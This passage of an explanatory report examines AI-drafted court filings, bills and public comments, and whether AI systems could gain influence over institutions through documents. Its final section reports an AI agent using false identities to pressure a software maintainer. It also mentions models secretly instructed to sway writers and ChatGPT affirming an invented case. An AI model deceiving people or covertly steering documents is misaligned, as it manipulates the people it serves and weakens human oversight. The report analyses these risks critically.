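Shah and Levy corrected for this timing problem by comparing only cases that had had at least 180 days to finish. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed when it attracted attention, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Using similar court records, they found nearly the same rise as Cohen-Sasson, from a long-term average of about 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025. But outcomes had hardly changed. Before the rise, judges dismissed about 60 per cent of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 63 per cent after it.

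The two results are compatible. If about 14 per cent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of the paper, offers two other explanations for the rise. The first is economic hardship. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But people who get sued are defendants, and Shah and Levy found that cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Hardship could still explain some of it, since people in debt also sue lenders and try to stop foreclosures.

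The second explanation is that the Trump administration cut back federal enforcement in 2025, which left people to bring their own cases. This fits the especially large increase that year, but it can't explain the earlier increase, because self-represented cases had already risen from an average of about 23,200 to 31,478 in the fiscal year ending in September 2024.

Georgetown Law also objects that AI-text detectors are unreliable, particularly on legal documents. That objection is weaker here because Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. The 18 per cent it flagged in early 2026 came from a sample that included lawyers' complaints, so the figure doesn't show how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

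AI is probably one cause of the rise, since growth is greatest in the kinds of case where writing the complaint is most of the work, and self-represented cases in 2025 exceeded their previous record in all but six states. Neither study can show how much of the rise is due to AI.

### More paper in each case

Courts have more cases, and more to read in each one. By spring 2025 a self-represented case averaged 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before chatbots, according to Shah and Levy. An entry can be a motion, a response, an order or a scheduled hearing. Because there were also more self-represented cases, their total entries rose by 158 per cent in the average court. Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use language models too.

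The courts finish these cases as quickly as they did before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be working longer hours or more efficiently, or they may be reading each paper less carefully, as in the invented office. Court records don't show which, because they include when a judge ruled on a motion but not how long she spent on it.

### The case for cheaper drafting

A worker who was unlawfully fired and can't afford a lawyer has the same rights as one who can, but she may never have been able to use them. If a chatbot lets her write an adequate complaint, the court has more work because it is hearing a case it should have heard anyway. Georgetown Law objects to calling such people a "burden", since they are using the only help they can afford.

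Many of the new plaintiffs seem to be getting something. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, according to Shah and Levy. Some settlements are token payments made to end a case, but others probably gave people money they were owed. Even at the same success rate, more cases mean more successes. Cohen-Sasson adds that a chance to be heard has value even for people who lose.

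Outright victories are still rare. Levy calls it "sort of unclear" whether people have gained more access to justice in substance, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The poorest people don't seem to have gained the most, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee the court waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release. But someone who can pay the $405 fee may still be unable to afford a lawyer.

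AI drafting can also give a court a second reviewer. In Los Angeles, most people sued over a debt never answer. A debtor who uses a chatbot to write an answer forces the collector to prove the debt, and has a reason to look for faults in the collector's papers. Georgetown Law points to evidence that collectors already use AI for their own filings, so banning it only for people without lawyers would make these cases more one-sided.

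Courts could instead try to keep up with the filings. Some federal judges want courts to adapt how they manage cases rather than restrict people who represent themselves, according to a summary of Sherman, in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*. Adapting will be slow, because a court has to buy a tool, test it and decide whether using it is ethical, while a plaintiff can start using a chatbot immediately.

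### Checking a text against a record

Software can do some of the reviewer's work, most dependably when it can compare a document with an authoritative record. The US House of Representatives uses its Comparative Print Suite this way. Since 1929 a House rule has required committees to show how a bill they approve would change existing law. For a large bill, experts used to spend weeks applying thousands of amendments by hand. The House released the Suite to its staff in October 2022, and it does much of this work automatically.

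Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), in *Executing United States Bills into Law*, explain how their software does it. Take a bill under which section 983(f)(8) in title 18 of the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, "is amended" by removing the word "or" where subparagraph (C) ends. The software

1. finds the amendment by looking for phrases such as "is amended";
2. translates the words before that phrase into a location and the words after it into an instruction;
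3. retrieves that part of title 18 from a database of current law;
4. looks for "or" at the end of subparagraph (C) and deletes it;
5. stores the amended text so that people can compare it with the original.

The translation follows a fixed grammar and doesn't use a chatbot. This is possible because amendments have a small vocabulary. In bills from 2005 to 2018, 130 words covered 97.3 per cent of all amending phrases, excluding quoted text and numbers.

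If the law has no subparagraph (C), or if that subparagraph doesn't end in "or", the software reports an error. It also warns if the word "President" occurs more than once and a bill deletes it without saying "each place it appears". A chatbot asked to show the amended law might hide the mistake by guessing what the drafter meant and producing a clean text.

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comparative Print Project* (2021), an error message can result from a gap in the database or a fault in the software, as well as from a drafter's mistake. These messages are common. Of 194,151 amendments in the Congress of 2021–2022, the software completed 69.15 per cent. For 12.35 per cent it couldn't find the cited provision, and for another 11.28 per cent it found the place but couldn't make the change. Nearly all of these bills predate ChatGPT. If most messages turn out to be false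 alarms, staff may start to ignore them.

The Suite came out before ChatGPT, though Engadget presented it as a response to the workload that AI-drafted bills have brought to the House's lawyers. Engadget also wrote that the Suite's error messages keep hallucinations out of draft bills, but they stop only some kinds of mistake. If a chatbot writes "section 45" instead of "section 54" in a bill that deletes particular words, the software probably won't find those words in section 45 and will report an error. If the bill adds a sentence at the end of the section, the software will add it to the wrong section without reporting an error. It also won't report an error if a definition of "state" leaves out tribal nations, because the new definition would still fit into the law.

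A simple citation checker for court papers looks up each volume and page number in a database of decisions and reports any that don't exist or belong to another case. That would have caught *Varghese*, the decision ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca*. To catch false quotations like those in *Fletcher*, the checker would also have to search each decision for the quoted words. Even then, it would pass a brief that quotes a real decision accurately but misstates what it means. A decision the checker can't find may also be real but missing from the database, as Schwartz assumed *Varghese* was.

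Suppose the reviewers in the invented office spent two of their four hours per draft looking up references. If software does this equally well, they can give each of 50 drafts the two hours of thought they used to give each of 25. They again catch 90 per cent of defects, and five a week get through instead of 15.

### Sorting public comments

A person or a program has to judge whether a public comment makes a good argument, because there is no record to check it against. Agencies have long paid for help with this. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by subject (Government Executive, 2026). He thinks software now does this quickly and rather effectively.

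At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is piloting AI that summarises comments and drafts replies, according to the National Law Review.

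Sorting comments by opinion does little to help agencies meet their duty to answer significant arguments. The engineer's objection to the cost of boiler tests would end up in the "oppose" pile with thousands of comments that gave no reason. Sorting by argument is more useful but harder.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tried to match agencies' replies to the claims they answered, using 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies since 2016. Their software first groups near-identical comments, so a mass campaign counts once. A language model then splits the remaining comments into separate claims. For each published agency reply, a fast program picks the 500 claims closest in meaning, a second program scores them, and another language model decides which of the best-scoring claims the agency was answering.

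The 2017 net neutrality comments made it possible to test the software, because the Federal Communications Commission had, unusually, cited individual comments in its replies. The software found 88 per cent of about 1,200 known links between comments and replies. Some of the missed links may have been weak, such as a passing "see also". A 12 per cent miss rate is acceptable for studying millions of comments, but an agency could lose in court over a single missed argument.

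Spangher and colleagues also used five language models from OpenAI and Meta to generate comments on 558 proposed rules, and compared the results with what people had written. With the basic prompt, only 18 to 30 per cent of the generated claims matched a claim that any person had made. About 60 per cent of the claims generated by GPT-5 mini concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's claims. Outright opposition to a proposal made up 5 per cent of GPT-5 mini's claims and 30 per cent of people's.

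When a model and a person commented on the same issue, all five models agreed most often with government or industry commenters. Four of the five agreed least often with labour unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68 per cent of the time and with unions 38 per cent. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, at 68 per cent for industry and 61 per cent for unions. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its tone more than its arguments. Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, though less so than with the models.

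The experiment tested how models write comments, not how they sort them. A model that rarely writes safety objections may still recognise them in other people's comments. But a model summarising 100,000 comments has to omit some points, and these results suggest it might omit a union's point about accidents before a company's point about costs. Agencies could test this by running their sorting software on comments whose importance they already know.

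### When one model judges another

A language model can detect problems that no database covers. A model reviewing the invented flood ordinance might flag that "named on the deed" excludes families who inherited their houses. But a model may overlook the same things when reviewing a text as when writing one.

Suppose a chatbot's draft laws contain 100 defects and two reviewers each miss 30 of them. If they miss defects independently, the second reviewer catches 70 per cent of what the first one missed, and only nine get through. If they both miss the same 30, the second reviewer adds nothing. To tell these cases apart, an office needs to know how far the reviewers' mistakes overlap, as well as how accurate each reviewer is.

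When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it answered that it was, so the errors of writer and reviewer overlapped almost completely. A model from another company might do better, but Spangher and colleagues found a lean towards government and industry in models from both OpenAI and Meta. This is only indirect evidence that models share errors in review, but some overlap is likely because developers train their models on much of the same text.

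Spangher and colleagues had Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, check 1,000 of GPT-5 mini's decisions about matching passages, and the two models agreed 92.9 per cent of the time. They could have agreed because both were right or because both made the same mistake. The test against the Federal Communications Commission's own citations and the checks by human readers, who confirmed 95 per cent of a sample of labels, are more convincing.

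An agency that relies on a model to sort comments could do something similar by reading a random sample of those the model set aside. If staff read 200 and find no significant argument, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the set-aside comments contain one. If the model set aside 20,000 comments, about the number of emails that the Southern California air board received, up to 300 could still contain a significant argument. Reading a larger sample would lower that limit but take more of the staff time that the software was supposed to save.

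The risk is greatest if models do every step. A company could use one to write its comments, and the agency could use another to summarise them and draft the replies. Officials often become attached to a proposed rule before the public sees it, and heavy use of AI could make them less likely to consider objections seriously, according to an argument in the Yale Journal on Regulation. An official who reads 50 angry letters from boiler owners may begin to doubt the rule. She is less likely to doubt it if she sees only a summary, such as "some commenters raised concerns about cost", and a reply that has already been drafted.

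## Could AI systems gain influence over institutions through documents?

Suppose one model summarises the public's comments on a rule, another drafts the reply, and an official approves it. She still makes the decision, but software has chosen much of what she reads and signs. Some writers think AI systems could gain a lot of influence over institutions in this way, without robots, weapons or legal authority. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

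1. Institutions turn text into action. When a council adopts an ordinance or a judge signs an order, other people have to change what they do.
2. Language models can write the text.
3. Reviewers let some of it through without examining it.
4. Therefore, a system that can only write could change what happens in the physical world.

The conclusion is hard to deny, but it isn't very alarming by itself. A lobbyist's intern can also affect the world by writing, and the 30-day deadline that ChatGPT added to Porto Alegre's ordinance already binds the city's water department. The main disagreement is about how much influence AI systems could gain and whose aims it would serve.

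### Where the argument comes from

The historian Yuval Noah Harari published a well-known version of this argument in The Economist in April 2023, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. He wrote that earlier fears were about machines using physical means to kill, enslave or replace people, but he thought the ability to generate language was a threat in itself. He also pointed out that human rights aren't in our DNA, and that people created them by telling stories and writing laws.

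Harari was largely concerned with what people believe. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him on fake news stories and on cults whose sacred texts a machine might write. A fake news story has little effect on someone who doesn't believe it, but a tenant has to obey a court order even if she finds it unconvincing. However, only a judge can issue that order, whereas a fake story can come from anyone.

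Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier had applied a similar idea to lobbying that January, in an essay republished on Schneier on Security as *AI and Political Lobbying*. They imagined a system that maps a political network and finds a legislator who has great influence over, say, corporate taxation but gets little attention from lobbyists. The system then works out which interest group she listens to and writes the right message for both. Other researchers had already built a simple part of this, a program that used a language model to judge whether a bill in Congress might affect a company and, if so, to draft a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

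*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff every level of government. Officials use their judgement when they apply a law, and police officers can refuse an order. If AI replaces people in these roles, the state has less need to keep citizens satisfied, as is already the case in some countries that live off oil revenue. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is".

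*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about documents depends less on that assumption, since GPT-3.5 was good enough to write Porto Alegre's law.

Documents could give AI systems influence in at least three ways: people could use AI to get what they already want, many drafts could drift in the same direction without anyone intending it, or a system could pursue aims of its own.

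### People who use AI to get what they already want

AI systems already influence institutions through documents. Rosário's AI-written ordinance passed, House conservatives prepared a budget plan with their own AI tool, and DOGE used ChatGPT's answers to cancel humanities grants. The best-known comment campaign is a weaker example, because its organisers deny that AI wrote the emails.

In these cases people set the aims, and AI mainly makes them cheaper to pursue. Sanders and Schneier noted that lobbying firms tend to work in a single state because laws and procedures vary so much. A firm with AI might try to get a provision into every bill before Congress, or into bills in all the states at once. Sanders and Schneier hoped that people who can't afford a lobbyist might gain some of the same power. But they expected the biggest institutions to gain most, because lobbying also takes money and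 insiders who "can walk the halls of the legislature".

Someone could also use AI to influence documents that other people write. In experiments, models secretly instructed to favour one side shifted the views of people who wrote with them. A company that supplies drafting software to hundreds of offices could give its model such instructions, and the offices might never find out.

### Drafts that drift in the same direction

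If a few models write many of the drafts, their habits could spread through the law without anyone intending it. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, measured how much models from different companies resemble one another. They took 195 New York Times debates, in which several invited writers had answered the same question, and gave the questions to models from five companies. They picked out the main argument of each human essay and one typical main argument for each model.

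Of the human arguments, 65.3 per cent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, or about how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

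The gap may exaggerate how varied ordinary writing is, because editors organizing a debate probably look for writers who disagree. Twenty aides writing memos on the same subject might repeat one another much more than those writers do.

Spangher and colleagues found a different kind of uniformity in AI models' comments on proposed federal rules. The models commented on almost every part of each proposal and usually recommended changes instead of supporting or opposing it. People's comments concentrated on a small part of each proposal, which shows an agency where the problems are.

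| Measure | People (%) | Models (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments unique within a New York Times debate | 65.3 | 3.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| Main arguments unique within a longer Boston Review debate | 78.6 | 18.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| Supporting arguments unique among essays with the same main argument | 41.0 | 9.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| Essays taking a strong side on a yes-or-no question | 76.1 | 63.4 | Kim and colleagues |
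| Provisions of a proposed rule that received a comment | 46 | 78–99 | Spangher and colleagues |
| Claims recommending a change to the proposal (GPT-5 mini) | 43.8 | 85.9 | Spangher and colleagues |
| Claims based on values (GPT-5 mini) | 26.6 | 4.5 | Spangher and colleagues |

Asking for variety partly helps. When Kim and colleagues told each model to make its essays as different as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45 and 82 per cent. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and it added many that weren't among them. All five models together still missed about a quarter of the human arguments, so an office can't fully solve the problem by consulting several chatbots.

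Some of the narrowing comes from post-training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers that people prefer. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models for the best solution to climate change before and after this stage, using 64 differently worded prompts. Post-training narrowed the range of solutions in the models' answers, while a model specialised in climate questions kept more of them. The method doesn't measure the quality of the missing solutions, and the narrower range would be an improvement if post-training removed only bad ideas.

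### Which way do the drafts lean?

Uniform drafts matter more if they also favour one side. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that chatbots' policy recommendations for the United States contained mostly left-leaning viewpoints, though another language model judged them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the models it tested mostly leaned the same way. Their answers favoured more social welfare and environmental protection and opposed restrictions on migration, but showed no strong preference on law and order. *POW* (2025) found a similar lean, though some companies' models expressed a wider range of views than others. Suvanto and colleagues warn that a chatbot used by a conservative politician could write text that contradicts her party's values.

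But in Spangher and colleagues' experiment, the models' output mostly agreed with government and industry commenters and agreed least with labour unions, which is not a typical left-wing position. A model's answers may favour a larger welfare state when it is asked directly, yet its comments on a workplace safety rule may focus on costs and procedure. Its answers to political questions are therefore a poor guide to how it will draft a regulation.

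In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, while the real share is roughly 40 to 45 per cent. They gave housing about four times its real share. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, produced allocations most similar to those of Claude, an American model.

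Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The twelve areas included education and justice, which the real budgets used for comparison don't appear to cover, so the models had less left for pensions. The prompt also mentioned housing shortages in both countries. The models' allocations varied widely. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent. The study is better evidence that a model's first draft of a budget can be far from a country's pension commitments than it is that all models share one social policy.

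Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to write the official justification for each of 15 Romanian legislative proposals. The models came closest to the real justifications for routine proposals, such as those carrying out EU directives. They did worst on unusual ones, such as funding for a particular religious institution, where they invented plausible reasons. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main danger is the models' ignorance of the local context rather than a stable ideology.

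Their study supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They scored how closely each text matched the official one but didn't measure its political lean. Explaining a bill someone else has written also leaves less room for slant than deciding what goes into it.

These studies tested essays, comments, budgets and justifications that researchers had requested. They didn't examine whether enacted laws are becoming more alike. Legislatures also copied from one another long before chatbots, and lobbyists' model bills produced thousands of near-identical texts. A journalist can trace a model bill to the group that wrote it and ask what the group wanted, but if a hundred towns got a clause from the same chatbot, there may be no person or group that wanted it.

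Shared mistakes are also harder to detect than unrelated ones. Suppose 1,000 towns draft an ordinance on the same subject, each draft has one bad clause, and reviewers in 900 towns remove it. If the mistakes are unrelated, the other 100 towns will have many different faults, and each can learn from neighbours that did better. If one model wrote all the drafts, those 100 towns may have the same fault, and comparing their ordinances won't reveal it.

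Each town may still have been right to use the model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that advice from a shared algorithm can help each person who follows it while making society worse off.

### A system with aims of its own

The claim that an AI system might use official documents to pursue its own aims is much more speculative. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. The case is relevant because a maintainer decides which changes go into a shared program, much as a sponsor decides what goes into a bill. But the tactics alone don't show that the agent had its own aims, because an agent might also use them to finish a task that a person gave it.

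ChatGPT's additions to the Porto Alegre law don't show this either. A model that continues text in a familiar pattern will add a deadline because laws usually have deadlines. The evidence would be stronger if a system pushed many users' documents towards the same result against the users' instructions, and changed its approach when reviewers removed its additions. Researchers would also have to rule out a hidden instruction from the developer or supplier.

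An ordinary chatbot has little opportunity to seek influence through documents, because it doesn't choose which council will ask it for a bill and can't follow the bill through committee. An agent that can send emails, remember earlier work and file documents has more opportunity. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people hand over the work because AI does it faster or more cheaply, so no AI has to plan to gain influence.

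### Are the drafts good enough?

Rabanos and Spaić write that commercially available models are still limited at drafting law, while *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) calls drafting perhaps what models do best in policymaking. Both can be right, because the second judgement is about fluent first drafts and restructuring unclear text. Lawyers who work on congressional bills complain of wrong references and badly chosen tax provisions. Such defects make a draft less useful, but it can still have influence, because a faulty clause binds people if it passes.

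### Sponsors and opponents

A model can't introduce a bill or sign a brief. The person who does decides what the document is about and will probably reject a draft that obviously works against her. This mostly limits a model's influence to details she doesn't notice or care about. Those details can still matter to others. For example, the negligence clause in Porto Alegre may matter to someone whose water meter is stolen.

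Comments can also supply the words of a rule. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that an agency had changed or added. The final rule used the commenter's wording in 10.8 per cent of the matches for changed provisions and 26 per cent of those for new ones. A language model made these judgements, and people who checked a small sample confirmed 80 per cent of them. The agency's staff still chose the words, and some may have come from elsewhere, but a commenter can put wording in front of staff without a sponsor.

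Opponents are a stronger safeguard, because people with something to lose will read a text closely, but they first have to realise that they could lose. In an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), Sanders and Schneier warn about "microlegislation", small changes to a law that serve a narrow interest. AI could make it harder to work out who benefits from these changes. Opponents may also miss a problem if they ask a model similar to the one that wrote the text to review it. Some documents, such as internal memos, never reach an opponent.

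### Money and enforcement

After a law requires water meters, someone still has to buy them and pay workers to install them, and an official can delay or refuse at each step. A model can also draft the budget, but it can't create the money.

This objection is strongest for decisions that require someone to build or provide something, and weaker for decisions to withhold something. DOGE needed little more than a list and some letters to cancel grants, and Aston Villa could carry out the ban on visiting supporters by not selling them tickets.

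The objection also assumes that people carry out the decisions. If software approves payments and sends out penalties, fewer officials can refuse to carry out a decision. Australia's system for penalising job seekers, for example, already relies heavily on automation. Kulveit and colleagues think officials' power to refuse helps keep states aligned with people's interests, and that AI could weaken that power.

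### Can institutions reverse a mistake?

Councils can repeal ordinances, appeals courts can overturn judgments and agencies can withdraw rules. Judge Neals withdrew his opinion a day after a lawyer listed its false quotations. If institutions can correct their mistakes this easily, a model's influence may not last.

But someone has to notice the mistake first. The lawyer could prove the quotations false by looking them up, but a plausible clause that quietly favours one group contains nothing false, so people may never think of it as a mistake. Reversal can also come too late, as it did for the supporters who missed the match in Birmingham.

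Institutions also need people who know enough to write something better than the AI's draft. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to invest less in human skills once they think AI will replace those skills. A council whose staff have stopped drafting laws might ask the model that wrote a flawed clause to fix it, and get back much the same text.

The chance of noticing a problem also depends on whom it affects. Porto Alegre's water department will probably complain if 30 days is too short a deadline for replacing a stolen meter. But if 10 days would have been enough, residents may wait an extra 20 days without knowing that the council could have set a shorter deadline.
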